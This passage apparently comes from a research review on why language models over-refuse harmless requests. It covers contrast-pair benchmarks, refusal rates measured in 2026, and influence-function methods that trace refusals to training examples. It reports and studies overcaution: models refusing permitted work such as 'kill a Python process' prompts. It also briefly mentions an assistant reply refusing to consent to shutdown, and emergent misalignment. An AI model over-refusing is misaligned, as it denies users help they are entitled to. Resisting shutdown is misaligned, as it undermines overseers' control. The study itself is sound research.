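Feng and colleagues did not test whether the training data causes the shortcut by retraining a guard on rebalanced data. Such an experiment would train the same starting model on two versions of WildGuardMix. One version would add harmful responses that contain a refusal phrase, correctly labeled harmful, and the other would add the same responses without the phrase. If the insertion test then gave clearly different flip rates across several random seeds, the lack of harmful responses with refusal phrases in the original data would be a cause of the shortcut. Lyu and colleagues' comparison of plain refusals with recoveries has this design,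 so the link between data and behavior is better established for the chat models than for the guards.

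## Harmless wording that sets off a refusal

Just as a guard can mistake a refusal phrase in a reply for proof of safety, a chat model can refuse a harmless request because its wording resembles that of harmful ones. This is over-refusal, which some researchers call exaggerated safety. It leaves users without help they should get. It is also evidence about what a model has learned, because a model that won't explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program can't be basing that refusal on harm.

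### Contrast pairs

The usual test uses contrast pairs, in which two prompts share the suspect wording but only one is harmful. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless prompts of ten types, such as double meanings, violent acts in video games and questions about history. It also contains 200 clearly harmful counterparts, made by changing as few words as possible. For example, "kill a Python process" (stop a running program) became "kill a person". A model that refuses both prompts is probably reacting to the shared wording, and one that answers both isn't safe. In the 1,000-prompt example, the pairs fill the cell for harmless prompts with the cue. They leave the cell for harmful prompts without the cue empty, because both prompts in each pair contain the cue.

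Llama-2-70B-Chat fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 21.6%, while refusing nearly all the harmful ones. Mistral-7B-Instruct fully refused only 0.8% of the harmless prompts but fully answered 64% of the harmful ones. GPT-4 had the best balance, fully refusing 6.4% of the harmless prompts and 97.5% of the harmful ones.

Röttger and colleagues attribute refusals of harmless prompts to lexical overfitting. If a word like "killing" occurred mostly in harmful requests during safety training, a model may learn to refuse whenever the word appears. They couldn't check this, because the developers had not published the training data. Two of their results suggest the explanation is incomplete. Llama 2 refused 24 of the 25 prompts that put violence in a safe setting, such as a game, although its replies mostly showed that it had recognized the setting. When the researchers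 removed the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, full refusals of harmless prompts fell from 38% to 14%. The weights were the same with and without the system prompt, so the associations learned in training can't by themselves account for the difference.

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of such prompts. A language model with few safety restrictions wrote 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, then rewrote each one as five prompts meant to look harmful but be harmless. Three other models voted on whether each prompt was safe. The benchmark contains 80,000 harmless prompts, a hard set of about 1,000 that at least three large models had refused, and 600 harmful prompts to catch models that answer everything. Most of the 32 models tested had become safer by refusing more of everything that looked dangerous. Across all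 32, refusal rates on the harmful prompts and on the hard set had a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order.

Labeling errors may explain a little of this. In a check against expert labels, the voting models labeled 16% of harmful prompts as safe, and Cui and colleagues calculate that up to about 1.8% of the accepted prompts are harmful. That share is higher among prompts that models refuse. As a rough illustration, if models refused all of that 1.8% and 10% of the rest, about 15% of the refused prompts would be harmful.

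### How much safety data it takes

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) controlled the training data in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 100 to 2,000 harmful ones, most of them paired with refusals. A few hundred of these safety examples made the model much safer but also led to over-refusal. On 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest, the researchers often preferred the answers of the model trained without safety examples to those of the models trained with 500 or 2,000, because the safer models tended to refuse. With 2,000 safety examples, about 9% of the training set, the model was overcautious on more than half of the prompts.

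The models also made the opposite error of complying with harmful requests. Bianchi and colleagues trained some versions on harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, and others on the same requests rewritten as instructions to produce a guide. The versions trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often. Those instructions lacked the question form that was paired with refusals in training. The same small dataset can therefore make a model refuse harmless requests and comply with harmful ones, depending on which part of the wording changes.

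*Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024) disputes that refusal examples are the cause of over-refusal. It reports that over-refusal also grew under its own safety method, which it contrasts with training on example refusals. This suggests that a model can learn to over-refuse without imitating refusals. The wording of the harmful requests could still be a cause, because the method still trains on such requests. A reward model can also learn over-refusal and pass it on to the model it is used to train.

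### Rates in 2026

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran public test sets on six production models in August 2026. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model refused in its own words, counting only cases where two judge models agreed. FalseReject is a newer set of harmless prompts that look harmful, and StrongREJECT is a set of harmful requests.

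| Model | XSTest, harmless | OR-Bench, hard set | FalseReject | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 80.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 97.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 94.9 |

These models now rarely refuse the safe prompts in XSTest, perhaps partly because the prompts have been public since 2023 and developers could train on similar ones. Over-refusal is still common on the newer sets, so a refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 refused just 0.08% of the company's own set of harmless requests.

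The trade-off has weakened but not disappeared. Haiku 4.5 refused the most prompts in both the hard set and StrongREJECT, while Gemini 3 Flash refused almost as many harmful requests but over-refused only about a fifth as often as Haiku on the hard set. Anthropic reports that, on its cybersecurity coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also over-refused more.

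Some refusals come from a separate classifier rather than the chat model. A classifier blocked another 17.4% of the OR-Bench hard set before Opus 5 could finish an answer, nearly three times the share that the model itself refused. Anthropic describes Opus 5's over-refusal as among the lowest of any recent model, which matches its low rate in the table but not what a user would experience on this set. For a later model, Fable 5.1, Anthropic says that classifiers will continue to block some harmless uses. Anyone tracing a refusal to training data first has to determine whether it came from the chat model or a classifier, because the chat model's training examples can't explain a classifier's decision.

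*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) extended the contrast pair to a triple, which sets the same protein-design task for three targets: a human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. Across 19 models given the same prompts, the rate of outright refusals ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The human-protein versions make up a third of the prompts, so the model with the highest rate must have refused more than 80% of them. The targets in those prompts are harmless, so the task description or the general topic must have set off the refusals. It is less clear whether the models had learned to refuse such prompts, because 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same automated reason code, which suggests a filter.

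### Taking the harm out of a training request

These tests show that harmless wording can set off a refusal, but they don't show where in training the association arose. Xue and colleagues started from the training data. They defined a refusal trigger as what remains of a harmful training request after its harmful intent is removed, and tested whether a model refuses such triggers.

One training request is for a way to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents from an office. The harmless version is for a way to access a filing cabinet and retrieve office documents legally and securely. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the harmless versions by first listing the harmless events in each request, then changing only what was necessary to remove the harm. To check each version, the researchers gave it back to GPT-4o and started again if the model declined to answer.

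GPT-4o also wrote three rewordings of each harmless version. Level 1 keeps every object and action and changes only the wording. Level 2 may drop one element, which in this example is the word "legally". Level 3 may drop any number of elements, and here the question is only how to obtain documents safely from an office, with no mention of a filing cabinet.

Xue and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 8B that its makers had altered to refuse very little. The loss had two parts:

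L = α · L_harmful + (1 − α) · L_harmless

L_harmful is low when the model gives the example refusals to harmful requests, and L_harmless is low when it gives the example answers to harmless ones. With α = 1, the model learns only from refusals, and with α = 0.2, most of the weight is on helpful answers. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refused.

| Prompt | Before training | Refusals alone (α = 1) | Harmless data mixed in (α = 0.2) |
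|---|---|---|---|
| Request with the harm removed | 3.6 | 100.0 | 71.4 |
| Level 1 | 3.2 | 100.0 | 70.6 |
| Level 2 | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 |
| Level 3 | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 |

The 100% refusal rate is weak evidence for refusal triggers, because a model trained only on refusals can fit its data perfectly by refusing everything. The last column is more informative because that model was also trained on helpful answers. Its refusal rate fell from 71.4% to 45.4% as the wording moved away from the training request, as expected if similarity to that request matters. After training on refusals that follow a short compliant opening, Llama-2-7B-Chat showed the same pattern, with its refusal rate falling from 66.9% to 31.7%.

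The experiment doesn't identify which part of the wording triggers the refusal. The sentence about the filing cabinet shares an object, a place, an action and an opening phrase with its harmful original, and the rewordings change several of these at once. Xue and colleagues suggest that even general phrases such as "Can you help me" can become triggers. Testing that would require adding the phrase to unrelated harmless requests and checking whether refusals increase.

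### Similarity inside the model

Xue and colleagues also looked for the effect in the model's activations. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on refusals alone and gave it ordinary prompts from the Koala dialogue collection. They compared each prompt's activations at the final token, from the 15th layer onward, with those for every trigger. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, and averaged each prompt's similarity to its closest 5, 10, 15 or 20 triggers. The prompts the model refused were more similar to the triggers than the prompts it answered were.

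This is only a correlation, and refusal may cause the similarity rather than result from it. The fine-tuned model refused about 95% of the triggers, and at the final token of a request it is about to start its reply. Two prompts that a model is about to refuse may have similar activations at that token because of the refusal direction, even if their wording has nothing in common. A better test would measure similarity before fine-tuning and check whether it predicts which prompts the model refuses afterwards.

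### Matched and generic harmless data

Xue and colleagues found stronger evidence in a retraining experiment that kept the harmful requests and refusals the same and varied only the harmless part of the training set. One version used about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. The other used 248 matched harmless examples, each consisting of a harmful request with the harm removed and a helpful answer. The table gives results for the same altered Llama 3, in percent.

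| Test set | Before training | 22,000 generic examples | 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, refused: everyday prompts (Koala) | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| Harmless, refused: school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Harmless, refused: database tasks (SQL-1K) | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| Harmless, refused: JailbreakBench, harmless half | 10.0 | 96.0 | 56.0 |
| Harmless, refused: OR-Bench, hard set | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
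| Harmful, not refused: SORRY-Bench | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |
| Harmful, not refused: JailbreakBench, harmful half | 80.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Harmful, not refused: HEx-PHI | 84.6 | 0.0 | 2.1 |

The matched examples lowered average over-refusal from 89.6% to 28.5%, although there were about ninety times fewer of them. But the model also failed to refuse more harmful requests, on average 4.4%, up from 0.5%. This increase was larger with reinforcement learning than with SFT, with failures to refuse on SORRY-Bench rising from 8.2% to 25.3%.

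Xue and colleagues' results for this experiment don't support their claim that their method brought over-refusal below its starting level. Across five harmless test sets and two models, over-refusal ended above its starting level in nine of ten comparisons and stayed at zero in the other. It did fall below the starting level in two of ten comparisons with other training methods. Their summary score can't be used to check the claim, because the same untrained model scores 89.95 in one table and 70.72 in another, while their definition gives about 45.

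Triggers don't easily explain why the model trained with generic data refused 96% of school mathematics word problems. A problem about apples has little in common with stealing documents. Xue and colleagues suggest that database tasks suffer because words like "inject", "drop" and "execute" sound dangerous, but that can't explain the mathematics refusals. Perhaps the model learned to answer prompts that look like Alpaca instructions and refuse everything else, a rule that fits the generic training data as well as a rule about harm does. This rule doesn't work on the matched data, where the harmful and harmless prompts share a source and a style, and training on that data almost eliminated the mathematics refusals. If so, matching helps because it removes every easy difference between the two kinds of prompt, not only the triggers.

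The generic and matched sets also differ in size and style, so the matched set's benefit might not come from its similarity to the harmful requests. A further comparison, in which Xue and colleagues replaced the matched prompts with level 2 or level 3 rewordings from the same requests, addresses much of this problem. Refusals on Koala rose from 21.1% to 54.6% at level 2 and 60.3% at level 3, close to the rate with generic data, while failures on SORRY-Bench fell from 8.0% to 3.5% and 4.2%. A close match therefore seems to matter, though it is odd that so much of the benefit was gone at level 2, which drops at most one element. Xue and colleagues report one figure per condition and no repeated runs, so chance may have contributed.

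They also counted refusals by phrase matching, which can overcount or undercount them. In Jordan's tests, phrase matching gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% from the judges, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Opus 5 it undercounted, giving 7.0% compared with the judges' 11.5%. Errors of this size couldn't produce a drop from 96% to 1%, but they could account for some of the smaller differences in safety.

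### How strong an association must be

In Xue and colleagues' harmful examples, every mention of a filing cabinet is paired with a refusal. In larger datasets, a word that usually appears in harmful requests will also appear in harmless ones. To learn how strong an association must be before a model relies on it, researchers can plant a cue in the training data, so that they know exactly how often it appears with a given answer.

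In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) wrote 21,606 training examples in which each of four subject areas (places, people, organizations and creative works) always had its own sentence pattern. A sentence pattern is a fixed sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, name, verb. The examples used facts that link two names, such as a city and its country or a book and its author. The researchers described the two names only as related, so that no word would reveal the area.

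They fine-tuned OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, in sizes of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and asked the models to supply the second name. They tested five versions of each sentence, first in its own area's pattern and then in a pattern from another area. The table gives the range of accuracy across the three sizes. The examples are simpler than the sentences in the experiment.

| Version | Example | Pattern of the same area | Pattern of another area |
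|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | "Where is Paris located?" | 0.92–0.94 | 0.40–0.51 |
| Synonyms | "Whereabouts is Paris situated?" | 0.91–0.93 | 0.40–0.43 |
| Antonyms | "Where is Paris undefined?" | 0.90–0.93 | 0.41–0.56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" | 0.13–0.24 | 0.24–0.27 |
| Paraphrase, different pattern | "Can you tell me where to find Paris?" | 0.53–0.84 | 0.44–0.63 |

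The antonym results are the clearest sign of a shortcut. Antonyms change or destroy the meaning, so "France" is no longer a sensible answer, but the models gave it as often as before. Random words lowered accuracy, so the pattern alone wasn't enough. Larger models did better on paraphrases, but the gap between areas in the exact version didn't shrink with size.

The drop from about 0.9 to 0.4 or 0.5 exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the neutral wording is ambiguous. If the wording is only that Paris has a relationship with something, the answer could be a country, a continent or something else. The pattern is the best clue to which fact the question is about, and a careful reader who had seen the same training data might use it too.

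Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in existing models and their real training data. When classifying the sentiment of short messages, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 0.85 with synonyms in familiar patterns and 0.48 in unfamiliar ones. But they had no record of which patterns each example had appeared in, so they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with its exact wording. That choice alone would be expected to cause some drop. They also found that sentence patterns can affect whether a model refuses.

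Testing only a perfect association doesn't show how much weaker it could be and still have an effect. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the association's strength in *Spurious Tool Use*. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as an agent that could search the web or run Python code. The training set had 500 factual questions, for which searching helps, and 500 mathematics problems, for which code helps. The agent earned a reward only for a correct final answer, so a useless search carried no penalty.

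The researchers added a cue to the factual questions, such as a tag that looks like a web index entry. They then gave the trained agent mathematics problems with and without the cue. On GSM8K, the agent searched the web for 40.1% of the problems with the tag and 0.9% of those without it. An instruction to put the final answer between two markers has no obvious connection with searching, but it also worked as a cue, raising the search rate on harder problems from 1.7% to 23.4%.

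Yang and colleagues repeated the training with weaker associations for the cue about answer markers. Strength is the percentage of training examples with the cue that were paired with the search tool, so 50% means no association. The other columns give the percentage-point increase in searches when the cue is present.

| Strength of association | Harder mathematics (DeepMath) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
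|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The shortcut largely disappears below 80%. The values in the lower rows are at most 2.1 points, close to the differences of 1.5 and 1.8 points in an agent trained without any cue. The sharp drop between 80% and 70% is less certain, because it was measured with only one cue, one model and a single 30-step training run at each strength. Yang and colleagues leave open whether it holds for other cues and larger training runs.

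A shortcut also seems to need a behavior that the agent has learned well and, in most cases, a cue whose meaning fits that behavior. When Yang and colleagues attached cues about code, such as a notebook header, to the mathematics problems, the agent didn't start running more code on factual questions. During training its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on mathematics barely changed, so it may never have learned a way of using Python that a cue could become linked to. Putting the same cues on the factual questions increased searches by at most 3.5 points. The researchers could remove the shortcut by rewarding the agent's decision about whether to use a tool. When they penalized each tool call that a judge model considered unnecessary, the cue's effect fell to at most 0.3 points and accuracy changed little.

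If refusals work in a similar way, "Can you help me" is an unlikely trigger in a normal training set because it appears in many harmless requests and its meaning has nothing to do with refusing. A word like "steal" is a much more likely trigger on both counts. But a refusal differs from a web search, and SFT differs from reinforcement learning, so the 80% figure isn't a reliable limit for safety data.

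Xue and colleagues' matched data support the same conclusion. With roughly one harmless counterpart for each harmful request, only about half of the requests that mention a filing cabinet are paired with a refusal, far below 80%. Yet the model still refused 59% of the OR-Bench hard set. One likely reason is that removing the harm from a request also removes words such as "break into" and "steal", so these words still appear only in requests that the model learns to refuse. OR-Bench and XSTest contain many harmless uses of such words. Röttger and colleagues had suggested training on contrasting examples, which for these words would mean adding prompts like "kill a Python process" as well as harmless requests about filing cabinets. Varying the number of such prompts in the training set would show how many harmless uses of a word it takes before a model stops refusing because of it.

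## A small model's refusals traced to single fine-tuning examples

Swapping one set of harmless prompts for another shows the effect of the whole set, but not which examples caused it. Retraining without each example in turn would take too much compute, but influence functions can estimate each example's effect from a single trained model. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) built on this idea to trace refusals in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, to 200 individual fine-tuning examples.

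### Deriving the influence function

Training looks for the parameters θ (the weights) that minimize the average loss over n examples. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), which brought the method from statistics into deep learning, starts by giving one example z a little extra weight, ε. The parameters now have to minimize

(1/n) · Σ L(z_j, θ) + ε · L(z, θ)

where L is the loss on one example. At the minimum, the gradient of this expression is zero. Writing g(θ) for the gradient of the average loss, this means

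g(θ) + ε · ∇L(z, θ) = 0

As ε moves away from zero, θ has to shift to keep the equation true. Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives the size of that shift:

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The example pushes the parameters along −∇L, and multiplying by the inverse Hessian gives the resulting shift in the parameters. The shift is large in directions where the loss is nearly flat and small where the rest of the data tightly constrain them.

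The last step goes from parameters to behavior. Let f(θ) be a number that measures the behavior, such as the log-probability of a refusal. By the chain rule,

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

A positive value means that giving z more weight would raise f. Removing z takes away its weight of 1/n, so the estimated effect of removal is the influence multiplied by −1/n.

The mean of 2, 4 and 9 is a model small enough to check by hand. The mean, 5, is the value of θ that minimizes the average of ½(x − θ)². For the number 9, the gradient at θ = 5 is 5 − 9 = −4. The Hessian is 1, so the influence of the 9 on the mean is 4, and the estimated effect of removing it is 4 × (−1/3) = −1.33. The actual effect is −2, since the mean of 2 and 4 is 3.

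The estimate is too small because it assumes that the mean changes at a constant rate as the 9 loses weight, when the rate actually increases. With extra weight ε on the 9, the mean is (5 + 9ε)/(1 + ε). Its slope is 4 at ε = 0, where the formula measures it, but 9 at ε = −1/3, where the 9 is fully removed. The relative error is smaller in a larger dataset because each number carries less of the weight, so the slope changes less when one is removed. With a hundred copies each of 2, 4 and 9, removing one 9 changes the mean by −0.01338, and the estimate is −0.01333. For a mean of n numbers, the estimate is always (n − 1)/n of the true change, which is two thirds for three numbers and 99.7% for 300.

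The same guarantee doesn't hold for language models. The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upward in every direction there, and a large network meets neither condition exactly. More data also doesn't help when a large group of examples is removed at once, because the total weight removed is then large again.

### Scaling the method to language models

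For a model with a billion parameters, the Hessian has a billion times a billion entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem with an approximation called EK-FAC and applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters, compared with 300 million in the largest earlier case.

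EK-FAC treats each layer separately. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the Hessian has a trillion entries. EK-FAC builds that block from two matrices of a million entries each. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the gradients at its outputs. It then corrects the scale in each direction. Inverting the two small matrices is enough to invert the whole block.

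The other slow step is computing the gradient of every candidate training text. Grosse and colleagues computed each gradient once and used it for dozens of queries, or searched only texts picked out by a keyword filter. The keyword filter is faster, but it can miss a text that influences the answer without sharing words with it.

One query was a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential texts all shared short strings with the reply, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and the second described a man close to death in a desert. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) reports the same trend for a math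 problem about clips. The small model's top text only contained the word "clip", while the large model's explained how to solve a similar problem.

Larger models therefore seem to draw on more abstract similarities, although phrase order still mattered. Surprisingly, influence fell almost to zero when a training text contained the same key phrases in the opposite order. Grosse and colleagues also caution that influence functions predict the results of retraining poorly in neural networks. The estimates match how the model responds to an example when it has to stay close to its current weights. The study examined only pretrained models, so it doesn't show what SFT examples contribute to a refusal.

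### Why one query finds lookalike text

Most uses of influence functions set f to the log-probability of a specific answer. This log-probability is a sum over the answer's tokens, so its gradient has a term for every token, including names, stock phrases and filler. A training text with the same words produces similar terms and gets a high score. If the query is a refusal that begins "I'm sorry, but I can't", other texts with that opening will rank high whatever the user asked for.

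Long answers make tracing harder. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) hid 97 unsafe examples among more than 41,000 others and tried to find them from a model's harmful answers. The few unsafe tokens had strong gradients, but the many neutral tokens outweighed them. The search worked better when it started from a small set of unsafe training examples that a classifier had flagged and people had checked. It then found more of the unsafe data than several safety classifiers did, but it requires some known unsafe examples.

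This bias makes it hard to tell whether a refusal rests on a superficial cue. The method tends to return influential examples that all share the prompt's wording even when the model has learned something deeper, so such a list is weak evidence of a shortcut.

### Asking about a concept instead of an answer

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, keep the formula and change the query. They choose a direction v in the activations of one layer that corresponds to a concept, such as sycophancy. A linear probe or an SAE feature can supply it. If a(x) stands for the activations on a test input x, the strength of the concept is the product v · a(x), and the influence of a training example becomes

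−∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

When the query is a direction for a concept, the words of the test input count only as far as they affect that concept. One test answer recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. Kowal and colleagues grouped the most influential training data for this answer by SAE feature. The standard method ranked groups about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants highest. With a direction for "evil" as the query, the top groups were about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

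The researchers tested the rankings on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly in general. They built four datasets, each containing half sound answers and half one kind of bad answer: extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code, or wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each, ranked the examples, removed the highest-ranked ones and trained again. A judge model then scored the new model for "evil" from 0 to 100.

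Concept Influence separated good from bad examples better than standard influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the highest-ranked 10–20% could produce a worse model than training on everything. For insecure code, the score rose from about 1 to about 10, which is still low. The method also beat standard influence functions for sycophancy on all four datasets, and the advantage broadly held for Llama 3.1 8B.

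The same paper derives two faster approximations. Both replace the Hessian with the identity matrix and ignore how the activations depend on the weights, which leaves a comparison between v and the example's activations. "Projection difference" measures how much further the training answer lies along v than the answer the model would have given anyway. "Vector filter" measures only how far the training answer lies along v. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, 142 with projection difference and 57 with the vector filter.

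The approximations work well when the training data resemble the behavior in question, but they can fail when the two are very different. When the bad examples were wrong mathematics solutions, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to identify them. A wrong solution doesn't look evil, even if training on many of them raises a model's score for evil. The full method did better on these examples, probably because it estimates what training on an example would do and not only what the example looks like.

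On ordinary data, the vector filter, which takes less compute, can be the better choice. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers. Training on all of it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8.

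Like the refusal direction, a concept direction can still include cues, wording that merely tends to appear with the concept. The attribution then finds training data for the mixture of concept and cues.

### From a component to a policy

The query can also be a part of the network. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) computed influence using only the weights of a single attention head, with f measuring how well the head performs its function. They studied induction heads, which continue repeated patterns by making B more likely after "A B … A". In Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters, leaving out the most influential texts, at most 10% of the data, made the heads appear later, and repeating those texts made them appear sooner. Leaving out or repeating random texts had no such effect. Many of the influential texts were highly repetitive, such as XML files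 and LaTeX documents.

The heads ended up about equally strong in either case. They began to form even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the texts. This suggests that the data as a whole caused the heads to form, while the influential texts affected how quickly they did. If refusals work similarly, removing the highest-ranked examples may change little by the end of training, even when the ranking is correct.

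Chen and colleagues' method needs a known component, and nobody has a complete account of the components behind refusal. Habibi and colleagues therefore use a simple formula, which they call a symbolic policy, to predict the model's refusals from its SAE features. They then attribute changes in this formula to fine-tuning examples.

### How the refusal study worked

The researchers ran 5,000 prompts, half of them harmful, through Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and recorded SAE features at its tenth layer. Of 12,288 features, they kept the 75 whose average activation differed clearly between harmful and harmless prompts. For each prompt they also recorded a refusal score, the log-probability of the words "I can't". They then fitted a ridge regression, a linear formula with a penalty on large coefficients:

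W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

X holds the feature activations, with one row per prompt, and Y holds the refusal scores. The penalty strength λ was 5. W contains one coefficient per feature, and a positive coefficient means the feature predicts refusal.

The 200 training pairs consisted of 100 harmful requests with refusals, from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset, and 100 ordinary Alpaca instructions with helpful answers. For each pair, Habibi and colleagues took a single gradient step from the original model and measured what changed on the evaluation prompts. The coefficients can move for two reasons. The step may change how the model represents the prompts (ΔX), or it may change how inclined the model is to refuse them (ΔY). To first order, with U = XᵀX + λI, the combined effect is

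ΔW ≈ U⁻¹ (ΔXᵀY + XᵀΔY − ΔU · W)

An invented case with one feature and two prompts shows the difference. The feature's activations are 1 and 2, the refusal scores are −20 and −10, and λ is 5. The coefficient is (1 × −20 + 2 × −10)/(1 + 4 + 5) = −4. If a training step raises the first refusal score to −15 without changing the activations, the coefficient rises to −3.5 because the model is now more likely to refuse the first prompt. If the step instead lowers the first activation from 1 to 0.9 without changing the scores, the coefficient rises to about −3.87. This is also a move toward refusal, although the model is no more likely to refuse either prompt.

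This split helps explain the results for a feature that responds to requests to characterize religious and ethnic groups. Refusal pairs and helpful pairs changed the feature's activations by similar amounts, but refusal pairs raised the refusal scores more. Refusal pairs therefore moved the feature's coefficient further toward refusal mainly by making the model more likely to refuse, and much less by changing how the model represented the requests.

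### What single examples did

The pair that moved this feature most toward refusal was the request "Identify the reasons why someone cannot speak English", answered with a refusal. Habibi and colleagues consider this a sensible match because questions about language ability relate to nationality and ethnicity. But the request is harmless on its face, and a language teacher might ask it. The pair could just as well teach the model to refuse innocent questions that touch on ethnicity, which would move the coefficient in the same direction.

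Other pairs affected features that had little to do with their subject. A refusal to "Compose a story about murdering a warthog" pushed a feature for violent scenes toward refusal, as one would hope, but it also pushed a feature for religious and ethnic groups toward refusal and one for copyright permission toward compliance. Among the ten features it affected most unusually, a feature for trivia and everyday productivity questions had the largest raw change, +0.94, compared with only +0.30 for the violent-scene feature. A refusal to answer a question about anatomy and sex mostly affected a feature for harmless requests for information in general. Effects like these could produce over-refusal, and a person reading the training pairs wouldn't easily predict them.

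### How much the stand-in captures

These findings all concern the formula, which correctly classified 69.6% of held-out prompts as refused or answered. Always guessing "answered" would be right 68.0% of the time, since the model answers most of the 5,000 prompts. On the roughly 1,000 held-out prompts, the difference is about 16 prompts, which could be due to chance. The formula beat guessing by more on a set of only harmful prompts, balanced so that the model refused half of them, where it scored 63.9% against 50.0%. It therefore partly predicts which harmful requests the model refuses, but it leaves most of the model's decision unexplained.

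Most of the large coefficients are negative, even for features that respond to harmful content. Habibi and colleagues interpret some of these as gaps in the model's safety training. They have direct support for this in the case of the religious and ethnic feature, because the model refused just 32.0% of the 50 prompts that activated it most, compared with 42.9% overall. But the regression has no constant term and the refusal scores are far below zero, so the features have to account for the low average as well as for differences between prompts. This alone would make many coefficients negative. The largest positive coefficient belongs to a feature that goes with fewer refusals in the raw data, and the researchers consider this coefficient a side effect of the fitting.

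Another doubt is that the change in refusal score may partly measure how fast the model learns a phrase. The phrase "I can't" covers about 88% of the model's refusals, and the researchers started every refusal in the training pairs with "I can't provide this." A gradient step on such a pair will make those exact words more likely, whatever other effects it has.

These objections don't affect ΔY, because the researchers measured it on the model itself and it doesn't depend on how well the formula fits. Averaging ΔY separately over harmful and harmless prompts would be enough to show which pairs make the model refuse the wrong things. The researchers need the formula only to assign the changes to features, which is the least certain part of the method.

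### Retraining without the suspect pairs

Habibi and colleagues then removed pairs that seemed to mainly affect the wrong features, and fine-tuned the model again. In one version, they used an automatic rule to select the pairs. In the other, a person compared each flagged pair with the features it affected most and decided whether to remove it. A judge model assessed answers to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The counts below follow from the study's precision and recall figures.

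| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 74 | 4 | 85.0% |
| All 200 pairs | 97 | 38 | 79.5% |
| Pairs removed by automatic rule | 96 | 36 | 80.0% |
| Pairs removed after human review | 96 | 28 | 84.0% |

Compared with training on the full set, human review raised accuracy by 4.5 points and the automatic rule raised it by 0.5. The model trained on the reviewed set refused ten fewer harmless requests and one fewer harmful request. The original model was still the most accurate, because fine-tuning added 23 correct refusals but 34 mistaken ones. A developer who cares most about harmful requests might accept that tradeoff, which is better with the reviewed set than with the full one.

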